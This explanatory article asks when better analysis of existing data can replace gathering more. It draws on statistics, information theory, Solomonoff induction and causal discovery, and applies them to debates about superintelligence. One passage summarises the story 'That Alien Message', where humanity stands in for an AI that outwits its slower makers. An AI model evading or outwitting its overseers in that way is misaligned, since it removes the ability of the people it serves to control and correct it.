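# Data-limited and compute-limited learning: when analysing existing data can replace gathering more

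## What it means to be limited by data or by computation

A learner is anything that uses evidence to improve its predictions or decisions, such as a statistical procedure, a machine-learning model, a scientist, or a whole field of research. A learner is limited by data when it has too few observations and has to gather more. It is limited by computation when its observations already contain the answer but it lacks the computing power, time or technique to extract it. The distinction matters for forecasts about very capable AI because a machine that thinks faster and better than people would directly relieve a shortage of analysis, but would relieve a shortage of observations only indirectly, if at all.

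A learner is *data-limited* if extra data would reduce its error more than further analysis of its existing data would. It is *compute-limited* if extra computation would reduce its error more than extra data would. Error here means the average gap between the learner's predictions and the truth. Analysis means everything the learner does with data after gathering them, including using more computation and better methods.

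### The learning cycle

Learning usually runs in a cycle. The learner makes an observation, analyses it together with earlier ones, and chooses what to observe next. Any of these steps can limit how fast the learner progresses. Observation is slow for astronomers who want to photograph starlight bending around the sun, since they have to wait for a total eclipse. Analysis is slow in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of records. Bottou and Bousquet point out in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that virtually every computer generates data, so the volume of data grows in proportion to the computing power available to process it, and faster computers alone do not clear the backlog. With space probes, much of the effort goes into choosing what to observe. A probe is so expensive that engineers take a long time to get it right and fit in as many experiments as they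 can, whereas a software team can try something, see where it breaks and fix it. This comparison comes from *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

The total time is roughly the number of turns of the cycle multiplied by the length of one turn:

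total time = k × (time to observe + time to analyse + time to choose)

where k is the number of turns. Speeding up one step therefore has a ceiling. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, so the trip becomes 2.5 times faster and not ten. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop. A laboratory that thought a thousand times faster would likewise still have to wait for its cell cultures to grow.

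The ceiling applies only while k stays the same, and better analysis can lower k. A laboratory can skip an experiment if it realises that its earlier results already answer the question, and it needs fewer experiments if it picks more informative ones.

### The doubling test

To find out whether data or computation is limiting a learner, one can double each separately from the same starting point, holding everything else fixed, and measure how far the error falls. The scarcer input is the one that reduces the error more when doubled.

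Suppose a forecasting model has an error of 12 points. Ten of these come from having too few examples, and this part halves whenever the number of examples doubles. The other two come from cutting the calculation short, and this part halves whenever computation doubles. Doubling the data would reduce the error to 7, while doubling the computation would reduce it only to 11, so the model is data-limited. After three doublings of the data, with computation unchanged, the first part has shrunk to 1.25 points and the total to 3.25. A fourth doubling of the data would reduce the error to about 2.6, while doubling the computation would reduce it to 2.25, so the model is now compute-limited.

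This is a simplified version of the accounting that Bottou and Bousquet use. They write a learner's excess error as a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the learner considers only a restricted family of rules, and the best rule may lie outside it. Estimation error arises because the learner fits a finite sample and not the whole population. Optimisation error arises because the learner stops calculating before it has found the best fit to the sample. The learner has a maximum number of examples and a maximum computing time. In this framework, a problem is small-scale if the examples run out first and large-scale if the time runs out first. A problem with a billion examples is still small-scale if the computer could have handled more. Extra data is no use to a learner that runs out of time before it has gone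 through its present examples, because it will never reach the new ones.

Some learners need more data and more computation at once. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. The test therefore needs a further run in which both inputs double. If the error falls substantially only in that run, the learner is short of both. Well-managed projects tend to reach this balance, because their managers spend on whichever input is scarcer until neither clearly is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same balance for language models, where the best use of a fixed computing budget is to make the marginal return from a larger model equal to that from more training data.

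Whether data or computation limits a learner can also change as both increase. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained small language models on varying amounts of text and computation, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts error from model size, data and computation. For a model with 30 million adjustable parameters, they traced the path along which error fell fastest. When text and computation were both small, extra computation helped far more than fresh text, even though text was scarce, because the model could still learn from further passes over the same text. Further along the path, error fell fastest when both grew in equal proportion. After that, fresh text reduced error most, and further computation brought diminishing returns. The model is tiny by current standards, so the order of these stages is more informative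 than the points at which they begin.

The limiting resource has also changed for machine learning as a field. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that researchers often regarded the amount of data as the limit in large-scale problems before large language models, whereas with these models the limit can be the computing budget. Two years later, Qin and colleagues describe data as a constraint because computing power is growing exponentially while the supply of good text is finite.

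Some researchers define the two labels by the supply of text rather than by the doubling test. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call a setting compute-limited when there is more natural text than their largest model requires, and data-limited when there is much less text than the training run requires. They associate the first setting with small scientific experiments and the second with training the most capable models. A model in their data-limited setting could still gain from more computation. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, models that also trained on machine-written rewrites of the same text beat the best run on the natural text alone.

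The test compares equal proportional increases and ignores prices, so it identifies the scarcer input without settling which one is worth paying for.

### More computation, better methods and elapsed time

More analysis can mean running the same method for longer or on faster machines, or using a better method on the same machine. A superintelligent system, one that greatly outperforms the best human minds at almost all intellectual work, would have both more computation and better methods. An experiment that varies only the amount of computation would therefore understate what such a system could learn from the same data.

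Bottou and Bousquet show that the choice of method can matter a great deal when computing time is limited. Gradient descent goes through all the examples to work out which adjustment to the model would reduce the average error, makes that adjustment, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model after each single example, chosen at random. The stochastic version is much worse at finding the exact best fit to a sample, but it learns better within a limited time because each step takes little computation, which leaves time for more examples. Under the least favourable statistical conditions they consider, computing time grows roughly as 1/ε² for ordinary gradient descent and as 1/ε for the stochastic version, where ε is the reducible error that remains. Halving that error thus takes about four times the computing time with ordinary gradient descent and twice the time with the stochastic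 version. These are upper bounds for simple linear models on large problems, and they give little information about the constants that matter in practice.

Methods have no obvious unit of quantity, so researchers measure an improvement in method by how much of some other input it replaces. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses computation, defining software progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given capability. It reports that this requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates are very uncertain. The figure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. An improvement can also be measured in data. The *data-efficiency multiple* is how many times more data a stated baseline method would need to match the better one.

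The amount of data a learner needs is also distinct from the time it takes to collect it. With enough clinics, doctors can collect a thousand blood samples in an afternoon. But finding out whether a treatment prevents disease over ten years takes ten years, even if the trial needs only a modest number of patients and many clinics take part.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* relies on this distinction. It responds to the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job before they could automate the economy, and that collecting these would take years or decades. It argues that AI systems far better than human researchers would first devise a learning algorithm with much higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that it needs much less data to reach a given level of performance. If the algorithm needs no more examples than a person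 does, gathering them would take only a few months. This argument is persuasive for work in which one attempt takes hours or days. It is weaker where the outcome of an attempt takes years to appear, because needing fewer examples does not shorten the wait for each one.

Better methods can also speed up observation. Planners expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes this to improved methods and equipment, which researchers used to map most of the genome in the final two years.

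### A small example: the median and the mean

Suppose a laboratory weighs the same object many times. The readings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the true weight, with a standard deviation σ of 10 milligrams. The laboratory can estimate the weight using the mean of the readings or their median, the middle reading when sorted. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average.

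With n readings, the variance of the mean is σ²/n. For large n, the variance of the median is 1/(4nf²), where f is the height of the bell curve at its centre. For a normal distribution f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance of the median is (π/2) × σ²/n, about 1.57 times that of the mean. A laboratory that uses the median therefore needs about 157 readings to match the precision of the mean with 100. The median is less precise because it depends only on the order of the readings, not on how far each one lies from the middle. The gap is smaller in very small samples. With three readings, the median's variance is about 35% larger than the mean's.

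For a laboratory that starts with 100 readings and the median, the possible changes have these effects:

| Change | Typical error (standard error) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 mg |
| Twice the computing power | 1.25 mg |
| Mean in place of median | 1.00 mg |
| Twice the readings, still with the median | 0.89 mg |
| Twice the readings, with the mean | 0.71 mg |

Computing power is irrelevant here, since a pocket calculator can handle either estimator. Using the mean improves precision as much as collecting 57% more data would. The Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem of statistics, sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimators, and for these readings the mean achieves that minimum, σ²/n. An unbiased estimate can therefore become more precise only with more data.

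Those data can also come from earlier weighings of other objects. If the laboratory knows from them that weights in the object's batch follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, it can pull its estimate towards the batch average. This makes the estimator biased for any particular object but reduces its average error across the batch. The knowledge is as useful as (10/2)² = 25 extra readings. It is a *prior*, the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data in question.

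The ranking of the two methods also depends on the assumption that the readings follow a bell curve. John D. Cook's *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* shows that the median is more efficient when the distribution has thick tails, meaning that extreme readings are common. With a Cauchy distribution, the average of a million readings is no more precise than a single reading, while the median becomes more precise as readings accumulate. A laboratory with such readings could keep doubling its data without improving the mean, but switching to the median would solve the problem at once. To choose the right method, however, the laboratory has to know how its readings scatter, and it can learn that only from the readings themselves or from past experience with the balance.

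### The question in dispute

Writers on superintelligence disagree about how much of science still has information left to extract from its data, like the laboratory that still uses the median, and how much has already reached the bound. Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" is a well-known statement of the view that a superintelligence would need very little new evidence. If Anyone Builds It concedes that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But it argues that existing observations sometimes already contain the answer, that a clever reasoner can often find a quicker test or run many rough tests in parallel, and that the constraint of needing experiments is "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". It gives examples of each kind of shortcut but does not estimate how often they would be available.

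In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will continue to get smarter quickly, but that its effect "will eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". The post objects that he gives no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans. That objection concerns how intelligent AI systems become and does not address what their intelligence could achieve while an experiment is still running.

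There is a similar disagreement about AI research itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI-governance institute GovAI, thinks the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. His reason is that designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising are skills that take real-world experience to learn. Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts there would be some delay, but expects companies to find ways to pay for the data they lack. The two disagree about how long the delay would be, which depends on how many learning cycles a much better reasoner would still need and how much spending could shorten each one.

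## How little evidence an ideal reasoner would need

An ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power and no errors of logic, would extract all the information in its observations. It would still need a minimum number of observations, which no improvement in analysis could reduce. In simple cases, information theory gives this number exactly.

### Counting evidence in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of hypotheses that remain. Thirty perfectly informative answers are therefore enough to pick one hypothesis out of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely ones.

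Unreliable answers carry less. Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time, and each question splits the remaining probability in half. A right answer multiplies the probability of the true hypothesis by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, a gain of 0.85 bits. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits, so the reasoner needs about 57 answers where 30 perfect ones would have been enough. The requirement rises steeply as the answers get worse:

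| Share of answers that are right | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 57 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 159 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 1,030 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These are averages, and a reasoner that wants to be nearly certain needs somewhat more.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the prior. A hypothesis with prior probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits of evidence in its favour, which is 2 bits for a prior of 1 in 4 and about 30 for a prior of 1 in a billion. Only bits that bear on the question count. A viewer may learn almost nothing from a second photograph of a motionless scene, even if it takes up millions of bits of computer memory.

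### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a reasoner could learn from bits that arrive very slowly. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one star per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People interpret the changes as the ones and zeros of a message.

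The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only 7 places, so the message is highly repetitive. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, it begins to nearly repeat itself. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the readers infer a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. Neighbouring cells are more alike within a row than within a column, which the readers would not expect of an ordinary flat picture. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or about 4.2 million bits, which took a month and a half to arrive.

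After years of analysis, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To avoid theories that fit the data only in hindsight, the researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and test how well their models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step in any leading automaton theory. The third grid shows how the movements are changing, and physicists revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the next three look as expected. The researchers now have a working physics of another universe, based on seven grids totalling less than 4 megabytes.

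Humanity turns out to live in a simulation run by the senders, who think far more slowly than people do. People outwit the senders over a period that lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity. The people in the story stand for an AI system, and the senders for its makers.

The story is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its author finds plausible, and he chose a message with regularities to find. Even so, a planet of Einsteins could not decide between the two theories after a decade of analysis, and needed 128 new bits to do so. The readers also began with mathematics and physics they had learned from their own world. One commenter on *That Alien Message* objects that a mind that had only ever received the signals would not have had that knowledge.

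Yudkowsky accepts that an extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, but he argues that people are nowhere near these limits. Another comment gives an example of how much more data an inefficient reasoner needs. Starting from a billion hypotheses (the comment mistakenly says a trillion), a reasoner that eliminates half of the remainder with each observation needs 30 observations, and one that eliminates a quarter needs 73. The less efficient reasoner needs about 2.4 times as much data however many hypotheses there are at the start. Yudkowsky thinks the multiple for human beings is enormous, but the story contains no measurement of it.

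He then claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence that watched through a webcam and updated its beliefs by the rules of probability would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newtonian mechanics might rank higher, but the machine would be directly considering it. He adds that the machine might guess it from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends. The third frame matters because two positions give only a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing.

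### What three frames of a falling apple could show

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed the claim in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* On titotal's reading, three frames of the apple would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and one frame each of apple and grass would make general relativity fairly probable. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible, but holds that what matters is whether the machine could use the knowledge to achieve anything.

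titotal grants that a single image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, and that a second, in which the apple has turned slightly, could reveal a solid object in three dimensions. After that the returns diminish fast, because the 21st frame adds little to the first 20.

The frames contain no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which in ten seconds would move each of them by about a nanometre. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation does not divide by the apple's mass, but this does not change the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Two apples falling side by side accelerate equally and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against attraction to a viewer who has never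 heard of the Earth.

Simpler laws fit the frames just as well. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force, or objects could naturally accelerate downwards. Explaining the fall by gravity requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. The viewer also couldn't tell how the pull depends on distance, because the Earth's gravity changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall. For an apple falling in a room, Newton's theory and Einstein's agree to about one part in a billion. Astronomers needed precise measurements of planets and starlight to tell them apart.

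titotal finally reveals that both pictures in the post are computer graphics, made with code that includes neither theory of gravity. This shows that such pictures do not imply general relativity. It does not show that a viewer would fail to consider it.

The comments are mostly about which theories count as simple. One commenter points out that general relativity also predicts Newton's inverse-square law, to a close approximation, so observing that law would favour neither theory. The ranking would then depend on which is simpler, and Einstein's theory might be about as simple as Newton's to a mind fluent in curved geometry. titotal answers that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is easier to simulate. The commenter replies that a theory can be simple to state and hard to simulate. titotal's better argument is that Einstein had strong independent reasons for his theory, from electromagnetism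 and special relativity, which a viewer of three frames would lack. The commenter says they are not defending the three-frame claim.

In another exchange, one commenter reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 bits, and another notes that images can supply a couple of megabytes. If the laws have a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, then 500 bits of evidence for them would be enough to offset it. But most of the bits in a picture of an apple describe its skin and the lighting. A webcam also records only three numbers for the light at each point, for red, green and blue, and so loses most of the spectrum that could have revealed what things are made of. To predict a picture, a reasoner also needs what a further commenter calls bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels through a planet, an apple and a camera. The commenter expects these to take many more bits than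 the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they made the bridge rules shorter.

Yudkowsky's literal claim holds for an ideal reasoner, but it is weak. Such a reasoner considers every hypothesis it can compute, so general relativity would be on its list before the first frame of the falling apple, and three frames would not remove it. The apple therefore contributes almost nothing. A physical machine cannot consider every hypothesis and would need some reason to try curved spacetime. Perhaps it would find one while exploring mathematics, but nobody has shown this. The stronger claim, that three frames would make the correct theory of gravity probable, fails because constant downward acceleration fits them just as well and takes less to describe. Hours of detailed video might make the correct theory probable, because fundamental laws could then make up for their longer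 descriptions by explaining many unrelated details. How much video that would take is unknown.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the formal version. In outline it works like this:

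1. Write the observations as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Choose a programming language that can express any computation, and give each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the observations so far.
4. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that print a one next with the total weight of those that print a zero.

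Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. The method therefore predicts another zero, although both programs fit the data perfectly. If the process involves chance, the relevant program calculates the probability of each possible next observation.

Solomonoff proved a limit on how badly the method can do. Take the difference between the probability it gives to the next bit and the true probability, square it, and add up the expected squares over the whole infinite sequence. As *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the result,

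total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. For a 1,000-bit process the limit is about 347. That allows at most about 1,390 predictions that are off by 0.5, or about 35,000 that are off by 0.1, in an endless sequence. If the process involves no chance, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a similar limit: the probabilities that the method assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most K × ln 2, about 693 in this case.

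The proof depends on a property that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls dominance. The true process is one of the explanations in the mixture, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the mixture gives any string of observations at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives it. Bad predictions lower the mixture's probability relative to that of the true process, and each halving of this ratio is a loss of one bit. The total loss is therefore at most about K bits, however long the sequence.

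This guarantee limits the method's errors but does not limit how many observations it needs. The errors can also come late. If a camera faces a blank wall for a year, the method can predict the footage very well without learning any physics, and then start making errors when the camera turns to the sky. The theorem therefore does not support the number three in Yudkowsky's claim.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) points out that for some versions of the mixture, the predictions stay bad on certain sequences that are random by the standards of the true process, though these sequences have a combined probability of zero. The paper proposes predicting from the single best explanation of the data instead, which keeps the total error finite on these sequences too.

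### Why no machine can carry it out

No computer, however fast, can run Solomonoff induction. This follows from an argument that Neth credits to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it. At each step, the program runs the method to find which bit it assigns the higher probability, then outputs the other bit. The method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its total error grows without limit. Solomonoff induction has a finite total error on every sequence that a program can generate, so it cannot be one of these methods.

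A computer can run approximations, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time, though even this search takes a lot of computation. Each approximation has blind spots of the kind that Putnam's argument constructs, and these can differ between approximations. Neth shows that two approximations may therefore never come to agree, even with unlimited shared data. The theoretical limit lies far above human performance, as Yudkowsky says, but it applies to a reasoner that nobody can build and leaves open how close a real machine could come.

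The method also depends on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed by now and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. In a language that has "grue" as a basic term, the simpler hypothesis is that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that the next emerald will be blue. Neth notes that some programming languages similarly make "zeros first, then ones" shorter than "zeros for ever", and a reasoner that uses one of them may expect a one after ten zeros.

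With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering, because a program of fixed length can translate any of these languages into any other. But the program's length counts towards K. If it takes 1,000 bits, the error limit for a 1,000-bit process rises from about 347 to about 693. When data are scarce, the choice of language can decide the answer. In the dispute over the apple, for example, whether general relativity is simpler than Newton's law depends partly on whether the language has curved geometry among its basic terms. Marcus Hutter, who has done much of the later work on the theory, would like a formal criterion for a "natural" language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls finding one the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

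### Predicting well without knowing the law

Solomonoff's theorem is about prediction, and a reasoner can predict well without knowing which law is true. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives an example in which two reasoners each see 100 ravens, all of them black. The first started by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. It now gives a probability of 101/102, about 99%, that the next raven will be black. Yet it gives the law "all ravens are black" a probability of exactly zero, and would still do so after a million black ravens, because it spread its initial belief evenly over infinitely many proportions, which left no weight on any single one. The second reasoner started with half its belief in the law and spread the other half evenly over the proportions. After the same 100 ravens, it is about 99% sure of the law. Both reasoners expect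 the next raven to be black, and they disagree about the law only because they started with different priors.

Constant downward acceleration, Newton's law and general relativity all predict the same webcam pictures of falling apples. An ideal reasoner could watch such pictures for years and predict each one correctly without changing the relative odds it gives to the three theories. This matters when it wants to predict something new, such as the path of a planet. It would then need to know which theory to trust, and more pictures of falling apples would not help it choose.

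## What existing data cannot settle, however well they are analysed

The median of a set of weighings is less precise than the mean because it discards some of the information in the readings. No estimate, however clever, can contain more information about the weight than the readings do. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality: processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about the world. In symbols,

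I(W; A) ≤ I(W; D)

where W is a fact about the world, D is the dataset and A is the result of analysing it. I(W; D), the mutual information between W and D, is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about W. The inequality holds when the analysis depends on W only through D. If a reasoner also uses other evidence about W, such as earlier experiments, that evidence counts as part of D.

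The laboratory has 100 readings of one object from a batch whose weights have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. The readings carry 1.16 bits of information about the object's weight. Their mean keeps all of it, while their median keeps about 0.91 bits.

The inequality applies to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Computation can still make information usable to a reasoner with less, and epiplexity, a recent measure of learnable structure in data, is meant to capture this. But on some questions the data contain no information, however many observations there are.

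### Cause and effect

Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise and how good their mood is, each on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores jointly follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. Two explanations fit equally well:

- Exercise affects mood: mood = 0.6 × exercise + noise
- Mood affects exercise: exercise = 0.6 × mood + noise

Both models have normal noise with a variance of 0.64. Any possible set of answers is equally probable under either model, so each respondent provides no evidence for one over the other. A reasoner that starts with even odds will still have even odds after a billion respondents. A hidden cause that affects both variables, such as good health, could also produce the same answers.

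A larger sample gives a more accurate picture of a distribution but cannot separate explanations that generate the same distribution, as Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of methods for inferring causes. In the survey data, the direction of the effect is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers choose 25 people at random and get them to exercise at level 2. The group's average mood should be about 1.2 if exercise affects mood, and near 0 if mood affects exercise. The standard error of the average is at most 0.2, so the two predictions are at least six standard errors apart. If the average stays near 0, the researchers would need a second experiment, in which they change people's mood, to rule out the hidden cause.

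With three or more variables, observation alone can settle the direction of some effects. Rain and a sprinkler on a random timer are unrelated, but on days when the lawn is wet, the absence of rain makes it likelier that the sprinkler ran, which suggests that both affect the lawn. Other structures stay ambiguous. Ni gives an example in which X affects Y and Y affects W. If the two effects are 0.5 and 0.8, raising X by one unit raises W by 0.4. With normal noise, the same data would also fit a chain from W to Y to X, or Y affecting both X and W, and in either case raising X would not change W.

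### How many experiments are needed

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments would settle all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, researchers randomise some of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and observe the rest. If they can randomise only one variable at a time, they need N − 1 experiments in the worst case, even if they choose each one based on earlier results. If they can independently randomise any number at once, they need log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. For 100 variables, that is 99 experiments in the first case and 7 in the second.

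Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed because each experiment tests many pairs. If researchers randomise one variable of a pair, they learn whether it directly affects the other. If they randomise neither, they learn whether the two are directly linked, but not necessarily in which direction. If they randomise both, they learn nothing about that pair. Each pair therefore needs either one test in each direction or a test in one direction plus a test for a link.

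One way to design the seven experiments is to number the variables from 0 to 99 and write each number as seven binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a test in at least one direction. Every pair also gets its second test, as long as no variable's number consists of seven ones. Only 127 is written that way, so with 128 variables the researchers would need an eighth experiment, in which they randomise nothing. The numbering fixes all seven experiments in advance, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run them at the same time, in a single turn of the learning cycle.

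These results hold only if there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. Researchers must also know exactly which variables are independent of each other in each experiment, which would in practice take a very large sample. The numbers are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables is directly linked, and prior knowledge can reduce them. Limits on what researchers can randomise increase them. If only ten of the 100 variables can be randomised at once, the formula gives about 26 experiments. Where hidden common causes may exist, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments that each randomise one variable, or 2 log₂ N that each randomise many, are always enough. For 100 variables, that would be 100 or about 14 experiments.

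### Assumptions in place of experiments

Added assumptions can sometimes identify the direction of an effect without an experiment. In *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012) showed that observational data are enough for their method, LiNGAM, if effects are linear, the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and there are no feedback loops or hidden common causes. *Functional Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2024) shows that the direction between two linearly related variables is identifiable if and only if at least one of them is not normally distributed.

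Suppose that X and the noise are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that Y = X + noise. If an analyst predicts Y from X, the errors range from −1 to 1 whatever the value of X. If the analyst predicts X from Y, the best straight line is X = Y/2, and the size of the errors depends on Y. When Y is 0, X could be anything from −1 to 1. When Y is 1.8, X must lie between 0.8 and 1, so the error is at most 0.1. The errors are independent of the predictor only in the true direction, so the analyst can infer that X affects Y. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the analyst could not tell which variable affects the other.

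Ni describes results that identify causal direction from other assumptions, either that effects are nonlinear or that all the noise terms have the same variance. Under the equal-variance assumption, an effect has a larger variance than its cause because its own noise is added to the variation that comes from the cause. The conclusion therefore depends on the units of measurement. If X has a variance of 1 and Y has a variance of 1.25, the method correctly picks X as the cause. If Y is recorded in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.31 and the method wrongly picks Y.

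If its assumptions are false, LiNGAM can give a definite but wrong answer. A barometer tracks air pressure almost perfectly, and air pressure affects wind. Suppose the relationship is linear, the noise is not normal, and the data contain only barometer readings and wind speeds. The errors in predicting wind speed from the reading would be almost independent of the reading, so LiNGAM would identify the barometer as a cause of wind. An experimenter could refute this by moving the needle and observing that the wind does not change.

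Shimizu and colleagues describe checks that detect some violations of their assumptions, and expect a model that passes to be approximately right except in contrived cases. This seems too optimistic, since the barometer case is not contrived and would pass the checks. They also acknowledge that observation can never fully confirm the assumptions, and that only experiments can verify a causal model. Even when the assumptions are true, noise close to normal gives little information about direction in a finite sample, as Ni notes, and *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) reports that in many real situations researchers cannot reliably detect that noise is not normal.

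### Noise and quantities nobody recorded

Noise sets a minimum error for any prediction. Let m(X) be the true average of Y for a given X, and g(X) any prediction of Y from X. Then

average of (Y − g(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − g(X))²

Better analysis and more data can shrink the last term to zero. The term before it doesn't depend on g, so no method reduces it.

For example, the readings from the laboratory's balance scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams. Suppose the laboratory uses the mean of its readings both to estimate the weight and to predict the next reading. The last column shows what would happen if the balance also read 3 milligrams too high every time.

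| Readings | Typical error in the weight | Typical error in predicting the next reading | Typical error in the weight if the balance reads 3 mg high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 mg | 14.14 mg | 10.44 mg |
| 100 | 1.00 mg | 10.05 mg | 3.16 mg |
| 10,000 | 0.10 mg | 10.00 mg | 3.00 mg |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 mg | 3 mg |

With an accurate balance, the laboratory can learn the weight as precisely as it likes, but it can never predict the next reading to better than 10 milligrams. The constant 3-milligram error also limits how accurately it can learn the weight, because a heavier object on an accurate balance would give identical readings. The laboratory would need a new kind of observation to detect the error, such as weighing an object of known weight.

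A noise floor also depends on what the observer records. Suppose draughts alone would produce 8 milligrams of scatter and other causes alone would produce 6, which together give the total of 10 because the squares add (64 + 36 = 100). The laboratory could have lowered its floor to 6 milligrams by measuring the draughts and correcting for them, but if it did not measure them at the time, later analysis cannot recover them from the readings.

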